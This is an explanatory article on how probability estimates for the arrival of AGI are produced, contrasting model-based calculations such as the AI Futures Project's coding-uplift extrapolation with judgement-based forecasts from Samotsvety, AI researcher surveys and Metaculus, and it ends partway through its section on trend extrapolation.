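# How probability estimates for the arrival of AGI are made: judgement, calculation and the difference between them

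## What a probability for the arrival of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms publish estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines. A timeline usually gives the probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date, such as 50% by 2031. Some of these figures come from a calculation that anyone can repeat, and others are a well-informed person's judgement. Most combine the two, and a published figure looks the same whichever way it was made.

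In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, ran the group's computer model with his own estimates as inputs. The model gave a 70% chance that a milestone called Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave an estimate of the same form in an interview, a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

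Halstead's 70% came from a simulation and Legg's 50% from personal opinion, but a reader cannot tell this from the numbers alone, nor what evidence was used or what discovery would change either figure. Halstead thought his model was overconfident and lowered its 70% to 60% by judgement, so his article gives both a calculated probability and a personal one for the same event and date.

### A distribution over dates

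A full forecast gives, for every date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, whose height at each date is that probability. A single probability and date are one point on the curve. The curve can only rise or stay level, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. It need not reach 100%, since the milestone may never come.

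Percentiles read the curve the other way round, from a probability to a date. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date at which arrival is as likely as not to have happened, and by the 90th percentile the forecaster gives only a 10% chance that the world is still waiting. The authors of the August 2026 update gave these dates for Automated Coder:

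| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three distributions have a long right tail, meaning they extend much further after the median than before it. Lifland's 10th percentile is about two and a half years before his median, and his 90th is more than forty years after it. This shape is natural for such a forecast because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades.

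The tail makes the median later than the mode, which is the single most likely date or year. Halstead's curve gives a 10% probability of AGI by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. Subtracting one figure from the next gives the probability for each period. The years 2027 and 2028 together have 40 percentage points, an average of 20 each. The year 2029 has 10, the next five years have 20 in total, or 4 a year, and the fifteen after that have 10 in total. His most likely single year is therefore 2027 or 2028, but his median falls at the very end of those two years, because half the probability must lie on each side of it and some of the later half lies beyond 2050. If five points moved from 2027 and 2028 to the years after 2050, the median would move to the middle of 2029, but the most likely year would still be 2027 or 2028.

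Forecasters seldom quote the average date because a few outcomes in the next century can move it decades later, and any chance that AGI never arrives makes it infinite. The median avoids both problems as long as the total chance of arrival exceeds one half.

The best-known confusion of mode with median concerns Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would probably exist by then. In November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent this, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. The title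 had matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began drafting in January 2024, but he moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out.

The group wrote the clarification because several newspapers had reported that its forecast had moved later, but had compared the old mode with a newer median or with the output of a newer model. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. The AI Futures Project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so the delay from his earlier median of 2028 is about two and a half years. Measured from the 2027 in the title, the delay is about three and a half years. His view had changed, but comparing a mode with a median made the change look a year larger.

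### Credence

A person who says "50% by 2031" is expressing a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number between 0 and 1. A probability for a coin or a card can be checked against a frequency, for example by tossing the coin a thousand times and counting the heads. A probability for AGI can't be checked this way, because AGI will arrive once or not at all, and there is no collection of similar worlds in which to count how often it came by 2031.

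The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, defined such numbers in terms of bets. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2031 and nothing otherwise. A person whose credence is 50% considers 50 cents the fair price and is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount. Someone who says 50% but would gladly sell the ticket for 20 cents does not have a credence of 50%.

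The betting picture also gives a minimum standard, which de Finetti called coherence. A person's credences are coherent if nobody can combine bets at that person's own prices so that the person loses money however events turn out. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to AGI by 2030 and only 30% to AGI by 2035. At those prices the forecaster will buy the 2030 ticket for 40 cents and sell the 2035 ticket for 30. If AGI arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it arrives after 2035 or never, neither pays. In both cases the forecaster loses 10 cents. If it arrives in between, the forecaster owes a dollar on the ticket sold and collects nothing on the ticket bought, for a total loss of $1.10. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a person avoids it exactly when their credences obey the ordinary rules of probability. This forecaster broke the rule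 that the probability of AGI by a later date cannot be lower than the probability of AGI by an earlier one.

Coherence constrains only how a person's credences fit together, not how high any of them should be. Someone who has read nothing about AI and gives 3% to AGI by 2035 and 97% to its absence is coherent, and so is someone who reverses those numbers. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from betting against either of them, yet at least one of them is badly informed. Probabilities for dice and weather can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. That check requires many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of AGI will supply only one.

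Betting is also an awkward way to measure someone's probability for the arrival of AGI. The stake is locked up for years, and money may be worth much more or much less to the winner in a world that has AGI. Ramsey knew that the value a person places on money and their taste for gambling distort real bets. It is safer to use the ticket to explain what the probability means than to measure it.

Forecasters who use a computer model commonly run it many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range, and count the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by a given date. That share is a frequency, but of simulated histories. If a person chose the ranges by judgement, the share still reflects that person's credences about the inputs.

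### Judgement-based and model-based forecasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, sorted the published timelines of the early 2020s into two classes. A model-based forecast comes from an explicit model of how the arrival date depends on certain quantities. The forecaster estimates those quantities and calculates the date from them. A judgement-based forecast is a probability that a person or group gives without an explicit model. The forecaster may have studied several models and been influenced by them, but did not use a stated rule to derive the probability from them. Epoch AI counted surveys of experts and the combined predictions of forecasting platforms as judgement-based, even though platforms combine predictions by formula, because the individual predictions are opinions.

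A practical test for telling a calculation from a judgement is whether another person could get the same number from the stated inputs and procedure. Legg's 50% is a judgement by this test, because a second expert might find his reasons persuasive and still say 35%.

A simple calculation in the August 2026 update passes. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Assume that it doubles at a steady rate, and the waiting time until Automated Coder is

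waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028, which is also the date the group's online calculator shows.

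The inputs to the formula depend on judgement. The evidence that Lifland and colleagues cite for today's uplift ranges from a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, found in a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to an average of 4 times in a survey of employees at the AI company Anthropic. METR's researchers thought their own figures too low. Kokotajlo weighed this evidence and settled on 2. The Anthropic surveys suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which he lengthened to 5, partly in deference to two other researchers who thought it was slower. With his other numbers unchanged, the formula gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2. The calculation is equally exact in both cases, but the date moves by about twenty months depending on the estimate of present uplift.

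Reproducibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it applies more to the individual steps of a forecast than to the whole. Halstead's 70% can be reproduced from his inputs, many of which are his own guesses. He cut it to 60% to account for possible bottlenecks outside the model and unknown unknowns, but no rule turns those reasons into ten percentage points. Using a measured input does not remove the need for judgement either. In the earliest version of the AI Futures Model, the modellers used time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. METR measures time horizons, but nobody has measured which time horizon corresponds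 to Automated Coder, and the modellers themselves doubt that any finite value does.

Some entries in Epoch AI's lists don't fit neatly into either class. Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model, biological anchors, is listed among the models and her later personal update among the judgements, though Epoch AI notes that she derived the update using the same model with revised inputs. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on AI forecasting, gave three rough probabilities for AI that transforms the world: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. To put his forecast in the same format as the others, Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to the last two points and ignored the first. The curve gives 24% by 2030. Epoch AI warned readers that the fit would miss important parts of his beliefs, and it plainly does, since someone who thought the probability was 24% by 2030 would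 hardly say "more than 10%" about 2036. The 24% appears under Karnofsky's name in a table of judgements, but it is a calculation that another person could reproduce exactly without knowing what he thought about 2030.

The test shows whether a number follows from what its maker has stated, not whether it is a good estimate. When an estimate is reproducible, readers can find the step they disagree with. A reader who thinks an uplift of 2 is too generous can change it and see how the result changes, but there is nothing comparable to change in Legg's 50%. However, a person can take account of things that no model includes. Halstead's reasons for distrusting his own 70% were of that sort, and they may well be right.

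### Which milestone

Much of the spread between published timelines comes from differences in how AGI is defined, not from disagreement between forecasters. According to The Decoder, Legg defines minimal AGI as an AI agent that can do the mental work ordinary people usually do. He expects full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. A headline that omits "minimal" therefore makes his forecast for full AGI look three to six years earlier than it is.

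The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work, which is close to Legg's upper level. It calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Automated Coder is narrower. It covers only software engineering, so an AI could meet it and still be poor at legal work, and the test is a company's preference rather than an exam score.

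Surveys of researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term with two different definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, uses both. The first, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, is machines that at least match an ordinary person in most professions. The second is machines that outperform humans at every task, which is close to the definition that Katja Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers in 2023. The second is much harder to meet, because a single task at which machines don't yet outperform humans is enough to delay it.

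Full automation of labour is defined by occupations instead of tasks, and means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues say this milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. On that wording, machines that can do every task can do every job, so the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour should be close. The researchers' median answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

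Deployment is another separate event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it spreads into widely used products; and it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may not be as long for AGI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

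If one milestone cannot happen without another, its probability by any given date cannot be higher than the other's. Legg's full AGI includes everything in minimal AGI, so his curve for full AGI must lie on or below his curve for minimal AGI at every date. No such rule links Halstead's 70% to Legg's 50%. A company might prefer AI to its programmers before or after AI can do the ordinary cognitive work of most people. The two numbers are probabilities of different events, so comparing them doesn't show who is more optimistic.

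### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecast can also be conditional, in which case the probability applies only to cases where the condition holds. In betting terms, a conditional credence is the fair price of a ticket that the seller refunds if the condition fails.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but in practice some authors had been assuming the opposite. The group chose the new condition because it thought this would tell readers more than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

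The condition makes a difference that anyone can work out, given two further numbers. Halstead's own estimate is 60% for Automated Coder by January 2030, given the fastest feasible progress. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that nothing holds AI back in the meantime, and that with a slowdown the chance of Automated Coder by that date falls to 20%. (Both figures are only for illustration.) The reader's unconditional probability is then

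0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

A milestone that was more likely than not by January 2030 is now slightly less likely than not, although the reader has not disputed any of Halstead's beliefs about the technology. The same calculation is needed before comparing the group's dates with a forecast that already allows for delays.

The condition attached to a forecast can be what makes it useful for policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bare 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official, because it does not show whether any available decision would change the figure. They recommend asking how timelines shift under different investments, strategies or diplomatic outcomes. The AI Futures Project's dates apply to one such condition, that nobody slows AI development down. If somebody does, the forecasts become hard to score. For example, if governments restrained AI development in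 2027 and Automated Coder arrived in 2033, the outcome would neither confirm nor refute a forecast that assumed no restraint.

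## Judgement without a model

A forecaster without a formula still has to turn evidence into a percentage and a date. Experienced forecasters usually begin with similar cases from the past, list reasons this case might differ, and imagine how the event could happen. They compare the result with their own earlier estimates and with other people's, then settle on percentiles and test them. Each step informs the next but doesn't determine it, so two people can follow all the steps with the same evidence and reach estimates decades apart.

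The forecasting group Samotsvety published one of the fuller accounts of estimating AGI's arrival by judgement (Samotsvety, 2023). Its members have a strong track record, though mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. They met on 21 January 2023, at Epoch AI's request, to revise their estimates for AGI.

They first agreed on an event. AGI would count as having arrived when somebody developed a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who knows more than 95% of the population and can consult experts. In an adversarial test the judges try in earnest to expose the machine, and the human participants try in earnest to prove that they are human. The system passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the people. The group knew that this was imperfect, since judges might still be able to unmask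 an AI long after it had become enormously valuable. Forecasters therefore followed the spirit of the definition and not its letter, which left each of them some room to decide what the event was. Eight of them gave numbers:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
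| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 | 2164 |

### Similar cases, reasons and paths

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and the base rate is the share of them in which the event happened. The class is fairly obvious for the re-election of a sitting president, but not for AGI. A forecaster might look at the seven decades of AI research that have passed without AGI, or at the AI milestones of the last few years, many of which came sooner than experts expected. A 1% chance each year amounts to about 18% over twenty years, and a 4% chance each year to about 56%, so the choice of class can determine whether AGI within twenty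 years seems more likely than not.

Teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed about whether to project from recent progress or from the longer history of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament for four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, quotes one team's account of its disagreement. The members who expected AGI within a decade were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two. The others were considering the roughly 75 years since the idea of AI appeared, during which optimists had been wrong many times.

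Forecasters sometimes choose a value halfway between two possible trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace. Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two. Nobody had a reason to expect progress at that halfway pace, and it continued at the faster one.

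Forecasters next consider the reasons for and against. The tournament teams who leaned towards early dates cited rapid gains in language and image models, and the hypothesis that AI needs only larger models and no further theoretical breakthrough. Those who leaned towards late dates thought that deep learning had limits that no amount of computing power would remove. One team listed war as a reason for delay, then noticed that it could also speed up development by causing an arms race. The reasons have no assigned weights, so the case for scale may lead one member to raise an estimate from 20% to 40% and another to raise it only to 25%, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's reasoning.

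Samotsvety's members also considered what AI progress would look like year by year, how likely a slowdown was, and whether China might blockade or invade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. They judged AGI by 2030 to be roughly 20% more likely if China did neither. If the 20% is a relative increase, it raises their estimate from 31% to about 37%.

The group had partly replaced the search for base rates with imagining paths in this way. Some members still gave substantial weight to formulas that derive a low probability from the long absence of AGI, but the group as a whole had moved towards what it called more direct considerations. Its members' estimates were also affected by the many hours they had spent using the newest systems and by the news that Microsoft was negotiating a new investment of billions in OpenAI. In late 2022 the group had put the chance of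 AGI within twenty years at 32%. A few months later its average probabilities passed 50% at about the same date, and no one could say how much of the change came from the Microsoft talks and how much from using chatbots.

### Other people's numbers, and the final check

Forecasters usually start from an earlier estimate of their own. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judges full automation of AI research within three years to be roughly half as likely as it seemed at the start of the year. Halving is a round, simple adjustment, and it is easier to judge whether a year's news made short timelines more or less likely than to work out a new probability from scratch.

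Forecasters also consider other people's estimates. One tournament team thought it wise to defer somewhat to forecasters who had studied the subject for a long time, unless there were strong arguments against them, and named Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecasting platform Metaculus. The team also quoted Holden Karnofsky's probabilities with approval because they drew on several methods. Those methods included a survey of experts and Cotra's model, so a forecaster who deferred to Cotra, the survey and Karnofsky would count some of the same evidence twice. Deference is reasonable for an individual who wants to be right, but it makes agreement among published forecasts weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the forecasters have read each other's forecasts.

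Samotsvety's members differed widely even after discussing the same long report on AI risk section by section. In an earlier exercise, eleven of them estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2100, and their answers ranged from 45% to 99.5%. Samotsvety (2022) published the estimates without the forecasters' reasons.

The last step is to fix the percentiles and see whether they fit together. Samotsvety asked for them in both directions: the probability of AGI by a given year, and the year by which it reached a given probability. Forecaster F8 gave 50% by 2050 and, asked the other way, a median of 2050. F1 and F6 gave no 90th percentile because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80 to 90%, mainly on account of other catastrophes that might come first. (The average of 2164 in the table leaves these two out, which makes it look earlier than the group's views warrant.)

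Dividing a forecast into single years is another useful check. The group's averages put about four percentage points on each year up to 2030 and 1.6 on each year from then to 2050. The chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, falls from about 5% to about 3%. A forecaster has to decide whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2037. It may be, since reaching 2030 without AGI would suggest that the problem is harder than it seemed. Forecasters can also check their estimates by imagining a bet. If F8, who gave 20% by 2030, would be delighted to pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI exists by then, 20% is lower than F8's actual belief.

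### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked much larger numbers of people about timelines, most of whom have no particular practice in forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to a survey from October 2023. All of them had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues.

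About 15% of the people invited took part, according to a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). The commenter suspected that researchers unworried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which counts against some kinds of bias but cannot show what the other 85% thought about AGI.

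Every respondent to a timeline question gave three points on a curve. Half, chosen at random, were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability by each.

To turn three points into a full forecast, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Gamma distributions are often used for waiting times. They start at zero, have a long right tail, and are set by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Two numbers are usually too few to make a curve pass through three points exactly, so the fit is approximate. The cumulative probability also approaches 100% over time, so a gamma distribution cannot represent the view, held by F1 and F6, that AGI may never arrive.

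The researchers then averaged the curves year by year, and the published median is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. If three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047, the average is 50% and the group's median is 2047, although only one of the three has a median of 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgements by the analyst. The procedure is reproducible, but its results depend on those judgements as well as on the respondents' opinions.

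The result for high-level machine intelligence, the milestone that covers every task, was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, again drawing its sample from the top AI venues, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. There were seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

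### The same future, asked about differently

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when labour would be fully automated, a milestone defined by occupations instead of tasks. Their median estimate was 2116, 69 years later than their median for high-level machine intelligence, although machines that can do every task could do every job.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reviewed expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though AI could do them better. The instructions told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, but some may have overlooked this. 80,000 Hours also says that respondents may not have thought carefully.

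Two differences between the questions could have contributed to the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. People who have just searched for the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than people thinking about tasks in general. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right, but the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys since 2016, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

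News reports usually quote only the earlier date. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about labour.

A smaller change of wording also mattered. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so the difference must come from the question. It is larger than the 13 years by which the combined median moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement is still informative, because both surveys mixed the two versions in the same way and even the 34-year median from 2023 was below the combined 2022 median of 37 years.

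Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from asking directly about tasks and 93 from asking about occupations.

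The results suggest that many respondents worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. If each researcher had come to the survey with a definite distribution over dates, the form of the question would have made little difference, just as people give consistent answers whether they are asked how old they are or when they were born. The respondents may still have had vague beliefs about AGI. A researcher may be sure that it is neither two years away nor two centuries away, but have nothing more definite in mind. Many medians would then fit that belief equally well, and the wording of the question would influence which one the researcher gives.

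The survey compares different people, however, and so cannot show that any one person holds inconsistent views. The tournament can. In a follow-up survey the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, which it defined as world output rising in a single year to more than 15% above its previous peak. It also asked for the probability of exactly that growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. The second deadline is later, so nobody's second number should be lower than their first. Yet the medians went down:

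| Group | Transformative AI by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| Experts in the field (23) | 15% | 5% |

These medians would be impossible if every respondent had given coherent probabilities. Respondents apparently found the growth more plausible when the question mentioned "transformative AI" than when it gave only the economic statistic.

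Superforecasters did at least give similar answers when the wording stayed the same. Their median answer to the growth question for 2100 was 2.75% during the tournament and 3% afterwards. A change over time in answers to the same question is therefore better evidence than a difference between answers to two different questions.

The audience can also influence an answer. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that they had twice unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high ones.

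### Metaculus and the older predictions

Anyone can submit a forecast to Metaculus, which publishes a combined figure. Its main AGI question had received nearly 2,000 forecasts by February 2026, when 80,000 Hours recorded a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a median of 2033. The question resolves when a single system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car from instructions, answers questions accurately across many fields, and solves programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

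80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one respect, because an AI that could do any desk job would not meet it if robotics lagged behind. It considers the definition too loose in others, because a system could meet all four conditions without being able to complete a long project or have a new scientific idea. The people who answer the question are also unusually interested in AI.

In 2020, the combined forecast's median date for AGI was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it had come forward to 2031, and over the following year it moved back to 2033.

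The Metaculus and tournament questions define AGI differently, though 80,000 Hours treats the definitions as identical when it compares the Metaculus forecasts with those of the tournament's superforecasters. Hadshar's account shows that the tournament question had no robotics test and instead required the system to learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, later than the Metaculus forecasts, even though their target was probably easier. Some of the difference is due to timing, because the superforecasters gave their estimates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released.

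People were publishing dates for human-level AI long before anyone organised surveys or forecasting platforms. In the best-known study of these predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of them in 2012, going back to 1950, and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. If one author in 1965 and another in 1995 both expected it in twenty years, at least one of them had badly misjudged how much work remained. Because the predicted dates kept moving later, the pattern suggests that authors were choosing dates near enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody would soon hold them to their predictions.

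The dataset supports little more than a suspicion. It contains fewer than a hundred predictions from six decades, all made by people willing to announce a date in public, who may have been more excitable than their colleagues. Many gave a date without a probability, so "in twenty years" might have meant a median, the most likely year or the year the predictor hoped for. Most predictions also fell outside the cluster.

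The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The 2023 figure lies within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but a habit of saying "about twenty years" would not have produced the other two. Respondents seem to have reacted to what AI could do, even if the exact figures depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

### Whether to state a number at all

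The main argument for judgement is that it can use evidence no model contains. Samotsvety's forecasters took account of the risk of a war over Taiwan, a deal still under negotiation and their own experience with new systems. A model includes such things only if somebody has found a way to measure them and add them to it. The heads of AI companies know what their unreleased systems can do, which is valuable information even though, as 80,000 Hours notes, they also have a reason to exaggerate. A person can also notice that a trend no longer means what it used to, while a formula will keep extending it.

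Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, accepts that people have such intuitions but thinks they should be wary of putting numbers on them. In 2021 he wrote that he had avoided turning his own into probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". A person may plan sensibly around a vague sense that AGI is fairly near. If they turn that sense into a date, such as 2035, the date is easy to remember, defend and build on, even though it expresses the original sense poorly.

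His broader reason was that people have nearly always been bad at timing inventions, even those they correctly saw coming. Two years before the first aeroplane, and again two years before the first nuclear weapon, some people still said the invention was fifty years away. He said that naming particular years harms thinking, and he worried about its effect on people's mental health. He admitted, though, that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution with a median well before 2050.

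The survey results give his worry some support. If asking for probabilities instead of years can double the expected wait, putting a belief into numbers adds errors that were not in the belief. But researchers could discover those errors only because thousands of people had stated numbers. They could also discover that some experts gave lower probabilities for later deadlines only because those experts had stated numbers.

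Nobody can score an intuition that its owner never states. Someone who felt that AGI was "fairly near" can claim to have been right whether it arrives in 2032 or 2048. Yudkowsky's own admission also weakens the case for keeping estimates private. A person who chooses a career or gives away savings because they expect AGI before 2050 is already acting on a rough probability, and stating it at least lets others argue with it.

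He did propose testing people who believe they can predict when AGI will arrive by seeing whether they can make bold and correct predictions about nearer events. Someone who distrusts every probability estimate for AGI can still say how likely an AI is to reach a given benchmark score by next December, and be right or wrong within the year.

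## Extrapolating a trend

The simplest way to calculate a date for an AI milestone is to continue a trend. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI progress that has been rising, fits a curve to its past values, decides what value would count as the milestone, and works out when the curve gets there. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the last step uses a general form of the earlier formula for coding uplift:

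waiting time = doubling time × log₂(value at the milestone / value today).

Some of these steps rest on measurement and some on judgement. The past values may come from tests or from people's opinions. Fitting a curve is a standard calculation once somebody has chosen the type of curve and how far back the data should go. The value at the milestone is always a judgement, because no AI has reached it yet.

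When the milestone is distant, an error in the doubling time matters more in this formula than a proportional error in the milestone or today's value. A forecaster who doubles the correct milestone, or halves today's value, gets a date that is one doubling time too late, however distant the milestone is. Using double the correct doubling time makes the whole wait twice as long as it should be.

### Coding uplift

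The uplift model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 extrapolates a trend. It assumes that the gain from AI, defined as uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. They consider the model the best simple way to predict Automated Coder.

The first row below uses Kokotajlo's median for each input. Every other row changes one of them.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at milestone | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
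|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo considered several estimates of today's uplift and settled on 2 by judgement rather than by a rule. His figure lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR measured and the average of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey. METR distrusts its own figures because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value, which would put the milestone in spring 2030. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, but that covers AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone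 is presumably higher.

The doubling time began as a calculation. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3. That twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings, each taking just under two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model at the end of that period, was ahead of the long-term trend in the capabilities of Anthropic's models. Lifland and colleagues therefore redid the calculation as if the model had come out when the trend predicted. This stretches the seven months to about twelve and a half and gives the 3.5-month doubling time that Kokotajlo lengthened to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

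Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This inflates the estimate of today's uplift, but it makes the doubling time wrong only if the bias grew over the seven months. Suppose employees always report three times the true gain. Today's uplift is then 2 rather than 4, but the true gain still rose twelvefold, from about 0.08 to 1, so the doubling time stays the same.

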